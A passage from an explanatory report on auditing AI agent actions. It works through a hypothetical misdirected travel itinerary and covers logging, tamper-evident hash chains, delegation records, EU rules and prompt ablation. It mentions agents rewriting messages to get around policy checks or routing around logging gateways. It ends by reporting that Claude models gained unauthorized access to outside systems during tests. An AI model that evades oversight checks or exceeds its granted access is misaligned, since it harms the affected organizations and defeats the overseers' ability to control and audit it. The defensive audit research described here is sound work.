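of which only 100,000 are new. A firm can avoid most of the cost by storing each message once and listing, for each step, which messages made up the prompt and in what order. When the harness compacts the conversation, it can add the shortened version as a new message.

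Cheaper logging methods discard evidence. OpenTelemetry lets software cut long messages short, and a logging system may keep only a sample of runs. Both are sensible for monitoring speed and error rates but unsuitable for investigating an incident, because the part cut from a web page may contain the planted instruction, and a discarded run may be the one that led to a complaint.

The record must also show who approved version 31. Programmers keep a history of every edit to their code, and *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends doing the same for prompts, with access controls to prevent unauthorized edits. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes that public bodies review each change to a prompt, record the reason for it, and keep logs that link every output to the exact prompt version. Model cards, the standard documents that describe a model, cannot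 provide this link because they don't cover the prompts that deployers write later.

Firms lose the reason for a change to a prompt more easily than the change itself. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reviewed research and commercial tools. Many kept a history of prompt versions, but none helped developers recall why they had designed a prompt as they did or identify which part of an edit had caused a particular behavior. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) suggests a "prompt genealogy" that stores each edit with its rationale.

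The rationale for an instruction can matter as much as its wording in dividing responsibility. Suppose version 31 of the prompt was the first to include the sentence about not involving staff. If the head of customer service approved it after a colleague had warned about misdirected documents, the firm bears much more responsibility than if nobody had foreseen the problem, even though the prompt would be identical in both cases.

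### When one missing field makes a rule impossible to check

Nian and colleagues work out what a record must contain by starting from the verdict that an audit should reach. They write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection of the record against later changes. Each item requires one property of the record. The five properties, which they call dimensions, are action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

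Action recoverability has two measures. The coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log retains for those actions. The travel agent took two relevant actions, a search and an email. Suppose an investigator needs the tool, time, arguments and result to reconstruct each one. The default log includes both actions, so its coverage rate is 2/2 = 1. But it retains only the tool and time for each, so its fidelity is 2/4 = 0.5, a gap that counting logged events would miss.

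Lifecycle coverage concerns phases of a run such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. In Nian and colleagues' example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contained only the successful email, an auditor could not tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the check. They also point out that when a phase is missing from the record, an auditor cannot tell whether it didn't happen or wasn't recorded. The sample record avoids this ambiguity for approval by stating that the configuration required none.

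Policy checkability is the extent to which an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent followed its rules. Nian and colleagues limit it to structural rules, which a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A check has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell, which they write as ⊥.

Let F be the set of fields that a rule π needs, let S be the nonempty set of steps whose records could help decide π, and let L be the whole record. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥. This is because, by the definition of "decidable", an auditor can decide π only if the records of the steps in S together contain every field in F.

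Suppose the travel firm has a rule that the agent may send customer documents only under a prompt version approved by the firm's privacy officer. The officer approved version 30, but only the head of customer service approved version 31. The sample record shows that the agent sent the email under version 31, so it broke the rule. If the log left out the prompt version but kept everything else, including the full text of every email, nobody could tell from it whether the agent had broken the rule. Logging more emails in the same way would not help.

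The time of the email may not show which version the agent was using, even though the firm knows when it introduced version 31, because deployers often introduce a new version gradually. If half of all conversations still used version 30 on November 12, the agent could have been using either one. The missing field would make no difference if the privacy officer had approved every version the firm ever used. The proposition does not cover that case, because it assumes that the rule cannot be decided without the field.

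Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep. Deployers can still use it to design a log, by first writing down their rules and then checking that the log has every field those rules need. This works for "send an itinerary only to people on the current group list", if the firm also stores the list as it stood at the time. It does not work for the model developer's instruction to protect personal data, because that instruction can be read in more than one way.

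Dividing responsibility for an action requires a record of the whole chain of delegation. If one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third party's tool, a log of the final call identifies only the last link. In the travel case, even the complete chain would run only from the organizer through the agent to the email service, leaving out the employee who failed to remove the group code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two graphs, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where content came from. The employee would appear only in the second graph, because they gave the agent no authority.

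Evidence integrity, the fifth dimension, covers methods such as digital signatures that make later changes to a log detectable.

Detailed logging need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It recorded the tool, arguments, output, time and policy decision, but not the full chain of delegation. The tests did not measure the cost of storage.

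Their evidence that most agents fall short is less direct. It is mostly 617 security findings in six open-source projects, and a project with security flaws could still keep good logs. They also have not measured all five dimensions together on any deployed system.

### From a list of events to a provenance graph

Even a complete log only lists events in order. It would show the search and then the email, but not what the email relied on. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes in between, the run fails even though every step ran in the right order.

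A provenance graph adds the missing links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on the subject and defines such a graph for agents. The graph's nodes are artifacts with content, such as prompts, bookings and emails, or events, such as tool calls. Its links express nine relations, grouped into four families.

| Family | Relations | Example from the travel case | How to establish it |
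|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, generate, update | The search used the group code and generated nine records | The harness usually logs it |
| Content | Derive | The itineraries reproduce details from the nine records | Compare the contents |
| Causal | Trigger, depend on | The sentence about staff may have led the agent to send without asking | Usually rerun the agent with something changed |
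| Evidential | Support, contradict, invalidate | The passenger's departure invalidates the group code | A person or model judges the contents |

Separating causes from evidence is particularly useful here. The outdated code helped cause the disclosure, because without it the search would not have returned the ninth booking. But the code gave no good reason to send that booking, since the passenger was no longer in the group. A graph whose only type of link was "influenced" would not show this difference.

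Wang and colleagues also label each link by its origin. Software can record a link directly, a person or model can infer it afterward, or the agent can declare it. They consider declared links the weakest, because an agent may cite a document that it did not use or that does not support its claim. A model's written reasoning counts as a declaration too.

Even a log of every token isn't enough to determine whether the agent would have acted differently without the sentence about staff. Wang and colleagues recommend that deployers log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun the agent and on people to judge the evidence. For the travel firm, a full copy of the prompt, the tool list and the tool results is therefore more valuable than a more detailed log of timings.

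It is hard to know how well existing systems trace an action from beginning to end, because there is no common test that a company could use to prove its claims. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the whole chain of provenance. A benchmark made for one part of the problem rarely includes the correct answers needed to test another. For example, tests of agents' memory contain no labeled attacks, so they cannot show whether a system would trace an action to a poisoned memory. The survey found its sources by following citations from 15 initial works, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark.

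Zhao tested whether links recovered from logs help predict which runs fail, using six collections of runs from coding, web browsing and database tasks. The baseline predictor used only the size of a run, such as its number of steps and tool calls. Zhao measured how often a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Adding features of the dependency graph improved the prediction in three of the six collections. The largest gain was in a collection of coding runs, from 0.663 to 0.804.

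Zhao then scrambled the graphs, changing which earlier steps each step depended on but not how many. The predictor did just as well with the scrambled graphs, scoring 0.811 on the same coding runs, and the average difference across all six collections was −0.0003. Apparently the number of links had helped the predictor, and which steps they connected had not. Two of the four graph features could not change under this scrambling, so the test might have missed a small effect.

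Part of the difficulty is that even a directly recorded link shows only that two steps touched the same data. In one collection of database tasks, Zhao had to link each consequential change to every earlier reading of the database, because the logs did not show which reading the agent had used. Similarly, a graph of the travel agent's run could correctly connect the email to the nine bookings, but it would not show whether the agent had paid attention to the group code in them. Provenance graphs can help a person investigate a known incident, but Zhao's results give little reason to expect them to detect bad runs automatically.

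### Records of a model's life

Several entries in the sample record refer to decisions people made long before the email was sent, such as choosing the model, approving version 31, and letting the email tool send messages without review. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records decisions like these, from the collection of training data through deployment to the handling of incidents.

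Each entry in the trail has an event type, a time, the person or system that acted, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Software records some events, such as the start of a training run or a change to a prompt template. Other entries record human decisions. An approval authorizes something, a waiver permits an exception to a normal control, and an attestation is a formal statement, for instance that a dataset is properly licensed. Each records who made the decision, why, and under what conditions.

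Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which model version and prompt were live, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. At many organizations, this information is scattered across configuration files, training records and email threads.

The travel firm's trail might show that it tested version 30 on group bookings but introduced version 31 without repeating the test, or that a manager waived the usual review of outgoing email for three months. A record of the run would not include either fact, and the trail would not show that the agent had sent someone nine itineraries. An investigator needs both records, and can connect them only if the record of the run includes the deployment and prompt version. A missing version number is therefore a more serious problem than the proposition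 suggests, because it also prevents the investigator from linking the run to the record of who approved its instructions.

Nian and colleagues criticize the trail for following the model's life cycle instead of the agent's actions, and note that its event types omit retries, delegation and tool calls with outside effects. The criticism is mostly fair. The trail by Ojewale and colleagues does record each request and response, but their sample software stores mainly fingerprints and response times, with an optional short preview. These records are enough to show that the organizer contacted the agent and received an answer.

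Most of the early entries would have to come from the model developer, since a travel firm does not know what data went into the model. The firm can record the model's name and version, how the firm got access to it, the license terms, and the documentation it relied on in choosing the model. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete trail shows the order of events but not their causes. They have built a small working version but have not yet studied whether such trails change how organizations behave.

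A trail can also become too long for anyone to read. Ojewale and colleagues expect continuous use and monitoring to produce millions of records, and call for tools that search and summarize them and flag violations. Structural rules are well suited to flagging violations because a program can apply them to every run. The travel firm could check each night whether every itinerary had gone to a member of the right group, and find a mistake within a day instead of waiting for a passenger to complain. But the check would need a reliable list of members. If the firm drew that list from the group codes in its booking system, the passenger who had left would still be on it, and the check would pass all nine itineraries.

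## Can records held by different companies be trusted and joined?

The model developer, the travel firm, the company that runs the mail server and the organizer each hold only part of the record of the travel agent's email. To combine the parts, an investigator needs some assurance that nobody has altered them and a way to tell that they concern the same event.

Different companies can keep accurate records that don't link to each other. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be correct, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

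### How a log can reveal later changes

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The travel agent's run might produce this chain (the fingerprints are invented and shortened).

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:41:02, organizer asks for "the whole group's bookings" | None | 4be1… |
| 2 | 09:41:05, search returns nine bookings | 4be1… | c27a… |
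| 3 | 09:41:07, agent emails nine itineraries | c27a… | 90d3… |

Suppose an employee later changes "nine" to "eight" in entry 2. The entry's fingerprint becomes, say, 5f08…, which no longer matches the c27a… stored in entry 3. A program that recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Even one extra space would change the fingerprint, so the writer and the checker must turn an entry into exactly the same characters. Log formats therefore specify a single way to write out each entry.

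The employee can repair the chain by replacing c27a… with 5f08… in entry 3. In a longer log, every later entry would also need updating, which a computer can do quickly. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the two remaining entries still match. Only someone who has kept the original final fingerprint, 90d3…, can detect either change.

A digital signature makes changes to a log harder to hide. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the entry's fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An employee who altered entries could not produce valid signatures for them without the secret key. But if the firm holds the key, it can rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

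Outside anchoring addresses this by sending the latest fingerprint to a service the firm does not control. This could be a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of when it received the fingerprint, or a public log or blockchain where entries can be added but not changed or removed. If the travel firm anchored 90d3… at 10:00 and altered the run after a complaint that afternoon, the run would no longer match the anchored fingerprint. The firm could still have altered the run undetected between 09:41 and 10:00, so more frequent anchoring leaves less time for such changes.

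Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods in a working system. It collects events into batches and computes one fingerprint for each batch by combining the events' fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To check that an event belongs to a batch of 100, an auditor needs only seven other fingerprints, not the other 99 events. The system then computes

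Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

where H is the fingerprint function, Mₜ is the fingerprint of batch t, ‖ means joining two strings, and Rₜ is the value it posts to a public blockchain. Because each value depends on the one before, a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

In tests on simulated agent workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different people different versions of the log, with no false alarms. This result is unsurprising given the mathematics, so the overhead is more informative. Recording added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30.

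A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten is enough for a firm's internal audits. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may find a time-stamping authority cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is most useful when companies in a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

Companies may also be reluctant to open their logs to each other. The same system encrypts each event with its own key, so the travel firm could let an arbitrator read the 09:41 email without exposing other customers' messages. But anyone who obtained the key for the whole batch, for instance through a court order, could read every event in it. Anchoring does not preserve the events themselves. If the firm loses or deletes the email, the blockchain still holds its fingerprint, but nobody can recover the text from that.

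### Four levels of protection, and their cost

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | What it means for the travel firm's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone with access could change "nine" to "eight" without leaving a sign |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no fingerprints bind them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it |
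| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the signatures without relying on the firm's system |

Only two of the earlier approaches surveyed make changes to records detectable. The scale also has no level for outside anchoring, so a firm that signs its own log and never shares a fingerprint of it could reach level 3 and still be able to rewrite the whole log. In a dispute between companies, who holds the signing key and who else has a copy of the fingerprints matter at least as much as the level.

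Aegis, the program that checks each tool call before it runs, produces signed and hash-chained records at level 3. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Most of this delay probably comes from extracting the content of the call, sending it to a separate checker, classifying it and applying the firm's rules, rather than from protecting the log. Agent Flight Recorder's delay of 48 microseconds suggests that fingerprinting alone is much faster, although the two systems ran different software on different tasks.

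False alarms will probably be a bigger problem for a deployer than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 120 of them blocked or held for a person to review.

### False entries and missing ones

None of these methods can show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the travel firm's software had recorded "eight itineraries" at 09:41:07, the chain, the signature and the anchor would all have preserved the false number. The methods also cannot reveal an event that never reached the log, because the chain would still be intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals, and add that once an attacker controls the computer that writes the log, nobody can rely on its new entries.

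The best protection against false and missing entries is to have more than one party write records. Two proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, do this in different ways.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which agents at the two lowest of five trust levels may write their own records. At higher levels, a separate component, such as a gateway that all the agent's tool calls pass through, should write the records and sign them with its own key. With a gateway, an agent could leave a call out of the log only if it found a route around the gateway.

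Sharif also specifies that a system the European Union classes as high-risk should write one record before it sends a message or changes anything else outside itself, and another afterward. If the travel agent's log contained the first record but not the second, an investigator would know to ask what happened after the first. The earlier record also provides evidence that a check took place before the action, whereas a firm could add a claim of approval to a later record after seeing the outcome.

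*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each participant record its own part. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions, and each outside service records the requests it receives. The mail company would then log the nine attachments it observed, whatever the agent had reported. If the travel firm's log listed eight, the investigator would know that one of the records was wrong, but not immediately which one. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators in every role collude.

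### Linking a user's authority to an agent's action

Even complete and truthful logs may not show whether an agent had permission to act. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account without their password. The user approves access once, and the application then presents a token that the service accepts as proof of that approval. In Luitel's example, the shopper may have approved purchases weeks earlier, so the retailer receives a valid token. The agent's provider has the instruction not to buy this shirt, but the retailer cannot see it.

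A delegation record is meant to carry such limits along with the authority. In an example by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the record names the agent that hands over a task, the agent that receives it, the permission to send email, and when that permission expires, half an hour later. It also contains one identifier shared by every record of the task and another that points to the immediately preceding event. An investigator can follow the second identifier from record to record, from the final action back to the user's request, even if the records belong to several companies.

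Permissions can also change during a task. A separate kind of record lists what an agent could do before and after each change, and who caused the change. For example, a user might approve a request that expands an agent's access from reading a calendar to editing it. By following these records in sequence, an investigator can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, which a copy of its current permissions would not show.

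Kühlewind and Birkholz apply this to a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveler ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be canceled. If each company has only its own log, the traveler cannot tell whom to ask for a refund. With linked records, an investigator could compare what each agent received with what it passed on to find the step where the word "cheap" disappeared.

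Delegation records would have helped less with the misdirected itinerary. Suppose the travel firm's agent had asked a second agent to send the email, and had given it permission to send email without mentioning recipients or group members. The record would show an unbroken chain of authority from the organizer to the ninth attachment, and nothing in it would mark that attachment as unauthorized.

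Luitel proposes more specific limits. The agent's provider would turn the shopper's request into rules such as "search for 15 minutes" and "no purchase", and the shopper would approve them before the agent started. The provider would sign the rules and attach a reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the rules at checkout. The provider would also keep the shopper's original words, in case it had translated them badly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already produces records of the limits a user approved, but it does not determine who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its records.

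This would work well for the shirt, because the shopper who approves the rules is also the person who would lose money. But the organizer of the walking group could have approved a clear rule about "the whole group's bookings" without the knowledge of the passenger who had left. To protect that passenger, the firm would have had to add its own limit.

Linked records also create a privacy problem. If an auditor can use an identifier to follow a task through five companies, those companies can too, and each can see from a full delegation chain who took part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or replacing the chain at a company's boundary with a code that hides the earlier participants. The code preserves privacy only as long as the company keeps the list of codes to itself, so an investigator would need that company's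 help to trace the task further.

### Two drafts, neither of them a standard

The two IETF proposals cover different parts of the problem.

| | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A format for the log of one agent session | A way to connect records from users, agents and services |
| Links between records | A hash chain within each session | Shared identifiers across companies |
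| Delegation | Names the agent that receives the task, with a fingerprint of the task | Names both parties, the permission and its limits |
| Outside evidence | Optional timestamps from an authority | Optional public log, and optional proof of what software was running |
| Content of messages | Fingerprints only, with any raw text stored elsewhere | Allows text, but advises storing sensitive content elsewhere |
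| Level of detail | Exact fields and checking steps | Provisional fields, with most specifications still to be written |

A company could implement much of Sharif's format now, since it specifies how to compute each fingerprint and check each link. But the format's delegation record has no field for the person the agents are working for, so connecting the organizer's request to a second agent's email would require additional information. Kühlewind and Birkholz include that connection but leave the exact format of their records to later documents.

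Sharif's method for deleting personal data could also help a firm hide an entry. If the passenger asked the travel firm to erase an entry, the firm would replace it with a marker containing the reason for deletion and the original entry's fingerprint. The marker would not match the fingerprint stored in the next entry, but the checking program would accept the break because the marker contains the original fingerprint. The firm could replace an entry in the same way without a request and give privacy as the reason. An investigator would see that an entry was missing but could not tell from the log whether anyone had asked for its removal.

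Both documents are individual drafts, which people can submit without the IETF's endorsement. Sharif's current version is dated August 19, 2026, and expires on February 19, 2027. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but the IETF listed the March version as an individual submission that no part of the organization had adopted. Kühlewind and Birkholz's current draft is dated September 7, 2026, expires on March 11, 2027, and has the same standing.

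In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a meeting to form a working group that would define common records and a way to pass identifiers between companies. The IETF declined the request on July 6, according to the proposal's history. The September draft shows that work has continued anyway. For now, a firm that adopts either design has no reason to expect its suppliers to use the same one.

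### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' output survives. For example, someone may copy a report written by several agents into an email without any record of which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues describe a method, implicit execution tracing, that can recover some of this information from the text itself if the people running the agents had prepared for it.

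A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. The method slightly changes these probabilities in a pattern set by a secret key, which leaves a statistical signal in the text. An auditor with the register of keys moves a window along the text, measures how well each stretch fits each agent's signal, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

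In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' contributions fairly accurately, with similarity scores of 0.912 to 0.949 out of 1. It could not recover which agents had communicated with each other out of view.

Performance was much worse when the researchers removed every agent identifier. The method identified agents correctly in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the first set of results is measured in tokens and the second in agents. A random choice among four agents would be right 25% of the time, but the other methods' scores near zero suggest that this measure is harder than a simple guess. A method that is wrong more than three times out of four cannot support an accusation against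 a particular agent or its owner.

Whoever runs the model must also add the signal as it generates the text, so nobody can apply the method to an incident that has already happened. Companies in a dispute would each have to trust whoever keeps the register, since anyone with an agent's secret key could probably imitate its signal. Even a correct result would identify only the agent that generated the words. The travel firm already knows that its agent wrote the email, and needs to find out why the agent attached the ninth itinerary.

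### Who has to keep logs?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duties to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs the system generates, and Article 26 requires the deployer to keep them too. Each duty covers only the logs that company controls and generally lasts at least six months.

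Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses the system. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model and uses it for its own business can therefore be both. The firm does not have to keep a hidden system message that it never received, and the three articles do not require the model developer to hand it over.

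None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026, although its current version appeared after the change.

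The travel firm would probably have no duty under these articles even in 2028, because answering customers about holiday bookings is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, whatever harm a misdirected itinerary might cause. If the firm used an agent to screen job applicants, it would have to keep that agent's logs.

Article 12 also does not specify a hash chain, a signature or any other way to detect changes. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish them. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers.

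Two logging standards were in draft by mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard whose first part covers logging, went to national members for comment in May. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that sets common requirements for logging events in AI systems, had reached its final draft. Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* in June that neither was finished. A company designing its logs now can use the drafts as a guide, but following them does not yet give it any legal presumption.

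U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require agents that act for a user under limited, revocable authority to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. But the bill does not expressly require records that connect across companies. NIST's draft plan from February would begin with agents that work inside one organization and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

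Neither the European rules nor the American bill makes anyone responsible for joining the records. A workable division of responsibility would follow what each party controls. The model developer can identify the exact model and announce changes to it. The company that builds the agent can make it record inputs, tool calls and results. The company that uses the agent can decide what to store, protect the log and respond to warnings. When agents from several companies work together, the operator of the software that coordinates them is best placed to give every record of a shared task the same identifier.

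These parties would also have to agree on how long to keep their records. If the travel firm stored its log for six months but the mail company deleted its own after 30 days, a passenger who complained in the third month would have to rely on the firm's account of what its agent had sent.

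## How can one test which instruction caused an action?

Even a complete and verified log of the misdirected itinerary describes only one run, in which the firm's sentence about staff, the organizer's wording and the outdated group code were all present. To find out whether the sentence about staff caused the email, an investigator would need to compare that run with one without the sentence, and no such run took place.

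An investigator can approximate how an agent would have acted under different instructions by running it again from the same prompt with those instructions changed. The investigator can repeat this any number of times, but can't return a human employee to an earlier moment to see what they would have done under other instructions.

### Removing one instruction and rerunning the agent

The basic test, called ablation, is to remove or edit one part of the prompt and see whether the agent's action changes. A model's output is partly random, so a single rerun proves little. The investigator has to use resampling, which means running the agent many times with each version of the prompt and comparing how often the action occurs.

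The travel firm would rebuild the prompt from its records, use the exact model version that ran on November 12, and connect the agent to a fake mail server so that no rerun sends anyone's itinerary. It would also need to define the outcome. A short program can check whether an email to the organizer has the ninth itinerary attached, which is safer than asking another language model to judge.

To test its sentence about staff, the firm can delete it, or replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length in case the prompt's length matters. It can't delete the organizer's request, because the agent would then have nothing to do. It has to reword the request instead, for example as "the bookings of everyone still traveling with us", so the test compares the effects of two wordings.

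Where each rerun starts also affects what the test covers. If it starts after the search, the nine bookings are already in the prompt, so the test covers only the decision to send them. If the rerun starts with the organizer's message, the edit may also change what the agent searches for.

The firm can't test every layer because it can't remove the vendor system message. If the model developer has retired the model version from November, the firm can no longer run the test at all.

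Suppose the reruns produce these rates, which are invented.

| Firm's sentence about staff | Organizer's original wording | Runs that disclose the ninth itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Replaced | 2% |
| Absent | Present | 5% |
| Present | Replaced | 10% |
| Present | Present | 60% |

Removing the firm's sentence cuts the rate from 60% to 5%, a fall of 55 points, and replacing the organizer's wording cuts it to 10%, a fall of 50. These falls add up to 105 points, although the highest and lowest rates differ by only 58.

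The sum is too large because most of the disclosures need both pieces of text, so removing either one prevents them and both tests count them. The firm's sentence alone adds 8 points to the 2% rate seen with neither text, and the organizer's wording alone adds 3. The remaining 47 points (60 − 10 − 5 + 2) appear only when both are present. In a dispute, each party could test only the other's text and truthfully report that removing it prevented most of the disclosures.

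Small effects take many runs to detect. If 5 of 100 runs disclose the itinerary, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The firm would need roughly 600 runs of each prompt to have a four-in-five chance of telling a rate of 2% from one of 5%.

### Dividing an effect that needs two causes

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. It can also divide a prompt's effect on the rate of an action among the prompt's parts, with shares that add up to the whole effect. The investigator adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the rate rises with each. A part's share is its average rise across all the orders.

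With two parts there are two orders. If the firm's sentence comes first, it raises the rate from 2% to 10%, and the organizer's wording then raises it from 10% to 60%. If the wording comes first, it raises the rate from 2% to 5%, and the sentence then raises it from 5% to 60%. The shares are therefore

firm's sentence: (8 + 55) / 2 = 31.5 points

organizer's wording: (50 + 3) / 2 = 26.5 points

and together they make 58.

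This is less objective than it looks, because averaging over both orders gives each part half of the 47 joint points, and nothing in the reruns requires an equal split. The firm wrote its sentence before the organizer wrote the request, so someone could argue for using only that order, which would give the firm 8 points and the organizer 50.

The shares also depend on which parts the investigator counts. Suppose the outdated group code is counted as a third part. With a correct code, the search would never return the ninth booking, so the rate would be zero whatever the instructions. The Shapley values are then about 23 points for the code, 20 for the firm's sentence and 17 for the organizer's wording. The share assigned to the firm's sentence has fallen by more than a third, although the sentence and its effects are unchanged.

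The choice of replacement wording also affects the result. If the firm had compared the organizer's request with one that was nearly as vague, the wording would have appeared to matter less. Even an agreed split divides only a difference in rates and doesn't by itself establish how to divide responsibility.

### What a rate reveals about a single email

The passenger wants to know why the agent sent one particular email. A rate measured over a thousand simulated emails can narrow the possible explanations, but it can't settle which one is correct.

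In 100 runs with the original prompt, 60 disclose the itinerary. Without the firm's sentence, 5 in 100 do, so at most 5 of those 60 would have disclosed it anyway. The sentence was therefore necessary in at least 55 of the 60, or 92%. By the same reasoning, the organizer's wording was necessary in at least 50 of the 60. These two groups must overlap in at least 45 runs, in which both pieces of text were necessary.

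A weaker effect leaves a much wider range of possibilities. If removing the sentence had lowered the rate only from 60% to 40%, the sentence could have been necessary in anywhere from a third of the disclosures to all of them, and the reruns could not narrow that range.

The calculation assumes that there is a fact about what each run would have done without the sentence. This is a little doubtful for a language model, because an edit to the prompt changes the probabilities of every later word, so it is hard to say which edited run corresponds to which original one. The calculation also assumes that the reruns resemble the original conditions, including any hidden system message, which the developer may have changed since.

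### Prompts with dozens of instructions

A real prompt may contain many instructions, and each one doubles the number of possible combinations. Twenty instructions give 1,048,576 combinations, not counting repeated tests. Prompt attribution methods estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output without testing every combination.

One shortcut is to remove each instruction in turn, which needs only 21 versions of the prompt. This works badly when instructions repeat each other. If two sentences both tell the agent to leave the staff alone, removing just one may not change the action, so neither will appear to have caused it.

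Another is to delete random sets of instructions and fit a simple formula to the results. Let F be 1 if the firm's sentence is present and 0 if not, and let O be the same for the organizer's wording. The best-fitting linear formula for the four invented rates is

rate ≈ −9.75 + 31.5F + 26.5O.

The two coefficients happen to equal the Shapley values, but the formula describes the agent poorly. It predicts an impossible rate of −9.75% when neither instruction is present, and 48.25% when both are, although the actual rate with both is 60%. A formula that only adds up separate contributions can't represent a joint effect. An investigator can add terms for pairs of instructions, but this requires many more runs, since twenty instructions form 190 pairs.

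A third group of methods uses the model's internal computations to measure how sensitive the probability of an action is to each word in the prompt. These methods need few or no reruns, but they require access to the model's weights, which deployers of closed models lack. They also measure the effect of a tiny change in the model's numerical representation of a word, which can differ from the effect of deleting the word.

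Accuracy is especially hard to establish for agents. An instruction may affect an early search and, through it, an email forty steps later, and none of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued has correct answers for a whole chain like this. Good results on short answers to questions are therefore weak evidence that a method works on long runs. The travel firm could check a method on its own case by comparing how far the disclosure rate falls when it removes the instructions the method ranks highest and when it removes the same number at random. If removing the highest-ranked instructions doesn't lower the rate further, the ranking is of little use.

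### Four incidents and a first explanation

In 2026, Anthropic used resampling to investigate real harm caused by its own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) reported a fourth incident and analyzed the first three much more closely.

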